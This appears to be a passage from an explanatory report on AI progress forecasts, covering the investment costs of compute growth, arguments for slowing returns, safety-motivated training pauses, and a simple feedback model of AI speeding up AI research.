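Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold growth in their compute requires fourfold growth in everybody's. The next table shows what different growth rates would cost if investment were $1 trillion in 2027 and chip performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year:

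| Yearly growth in compute | Doublings a year | Yearly growth in investment needed | Investment in 2030 | Share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.0 | 2.7× | $19tn | 19% |
| 3× | 1.6 | 2.0× | $8tn | 8% |
| 2.5× | 1.3 | 1.7× | $4.7tn | 4.5% |
| 1.5× | 0.6 | none | $1tn | 1% |

A year later, the first row would require about half of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The 2.5-fold row would also require an extraordinary commitment, but governments have devoted larger shares of output to a single purpose in wartime.

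The last row is the 1.5-fold case from the start of this section, and it shows why Epoch AI expects a slowdown but no sudden "wall". If investment merely stopped growing, the industry would still buy more computing power each year than the year before. For the first few years the installed stock would grow faster than 1.5-fold, because each year's purchases would be large compared with that stock. A fall in investment would be more serious, since chips wear out and become obsolete.

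### Slower progress from 2027

Ord also expects slower progress, but his argument is mainly about how much each doubling brings rather than how many the world can afford, which is Epoch AI's main concern. According to Tremlett and Ord, he wrote in February 2026 that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with perhaps a small slowdown in 2026.

Ord chose a later date because developers could still increase the compute they used for reinforcement learning. He thought it could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and about tenfold again after that, since OpenAI had already done a pre-training run of that size for GPT-4.5. He also expected more spending on inference to keep lifting time horizons for a while.

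Ord expects compute scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half. When a reader asked whether it would halve again with each generation, Ord said the decline would be hard to describe in detail, because pre-training, RL and inference each behave differently and somebody might find something new to scale. He compares this possibility to Moore's Law, the long-running increase in transistors per chip, in which one technology took over as another levelled off.

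The forecast is hard to test. Fast progress in 2026 doesn't count against it, and fast progress in 2027 could come from better methods or from a new kind of scaling, both of which Ord allows for. It would be easier to test if developers published what a doubling of compute adds under their current methods. If each doubling became worth half as much and compute growth also fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, compute would add only a third as much progress each year as it does now.

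### Pauses for safety

Developers may also hold back training for reasons unrelated to returns. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model in 2026 because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In September, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used the time to make them safer. Zvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow down on its own.

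A pause in training postpones the doublings but doesn't necessarily reduce their number. If a developer pauses for six months while its stock of chips keeps growing fourfold a year, it has twice as much compute when it resumes and could train a larger model than the one it put off. The pause slows capability growth for longer if it also leads companies to cancel chip orders, or if regulators limit the size of training runs.

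### When AI speeds up AI research

The forecasts so far take the rate at which methods improve as given. AI might raise that rate by doing part of the research, and progress could then speed up even if compute grew more slowly.

Suppose a new method doubles efficiency, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of further doublings of efficiency that their extra work eventually brings. Those r doublings allow still more AI researchers, who bring another r² doublings, and so on. If r is below 1, the original doubling leads to

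1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

doublings in all. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the loop sustains itself.

| r | Total doublings of efficiency from one original doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The value of r depends on how much extra researchers help and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If doubling the number of researchers makes the work 2^p times as fast, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^b times as much work as the one before, then r = p/b. At r = 1, AI researchers multiply just fast enough to keep the doublings at a steady pace. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which people call an intelligence explosion.

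Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is r = 1, its present strength is 0.1 to 0.2. At that strength, the loop would add 11% to 25% to the progress that people would make without it, which is useful but far from an explosion. Naam expects AI to improve itself with growing independence but diminishing returns, and he doubts that a runaway loop is possible without a major conceptual breakthrough.

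He supports this with OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time were about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average for the period. Naam uses Epoch's capabilities index and its rough conversion to time horizons to calculate that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks 16 times as long, about four hours, at the same success rate. Anthropic reports that its models help with or lead more than 90% of its research tasks but complete none of them entirely on their own.

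These records show that AI can't yet replace researchers, but they are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up their work. If an agent saves a researcher two hours but needs five minutes of correction, the task still counts as one that required help. Naam accepts that the tasks inside OpenAI differ from METR's, that better data are needed, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam's estimate also describes the loop at one moment, and the loop's strength, r, could change. For example, if r doubled every year, it would rise from 0.1 or 0.2 to 1 in about two to three and a half years. It might rise quickly once AI can do the parts of research that still need people, since those parts now slow down the rest. It might also fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

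People who expect acceleration can point to signs that the loop is growing stronger. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI research soon becomes automated, and its forecasters say events are following it more closely than they expected. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that it didn't attribute to faster growth in compute, which also fits a stronger loop. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents is doubling roughly every month. But spending measures how much AI the researchers use, and the number of experiments they run has grown far more slowly.

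Zvi reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company says in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. According to the Arizona Daily Star, Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that using AI in research may make capabilities advance faster than the company can develop safety measures for them. A company selling shares has reasons to describe both its prospects and its risks in strong terms, so neither statement is good evidence of how strong this feedback loop is.

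The number of automated researchers probably won't be the main obstacle. According to Epoch AI, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could achieve less than might be expected from their number, because somebody has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

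This objection affects r directly, through p. Ord estimated p at between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's agents, while the model by Chan and colleagues implies a p of about 1.4. All else equal, the higher figure makes the loop two to three times as strong. Suppose r would be 1.5 if doubling the number of researchers always doubled the pace of research. With Ord's range, r would be between 0.75 and 1.05, so the same research programme could either fade out or sustain itself. Better ways of organising large teams of agents would raise p, and AI might help find them.

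The loop could also matter a great deal without sustaining itself. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, methods would have to become 8 times as efficient each year, instead of 3 times, to make up for it. That means efficiency would have to double 1.9 times as often. If people kept contributing as much as they do now, r would have to rise from Naam's 0.1–0.2 to about 0.5–0.6. Researchers would have to achieve that while compute for their experiments grew more slowly.
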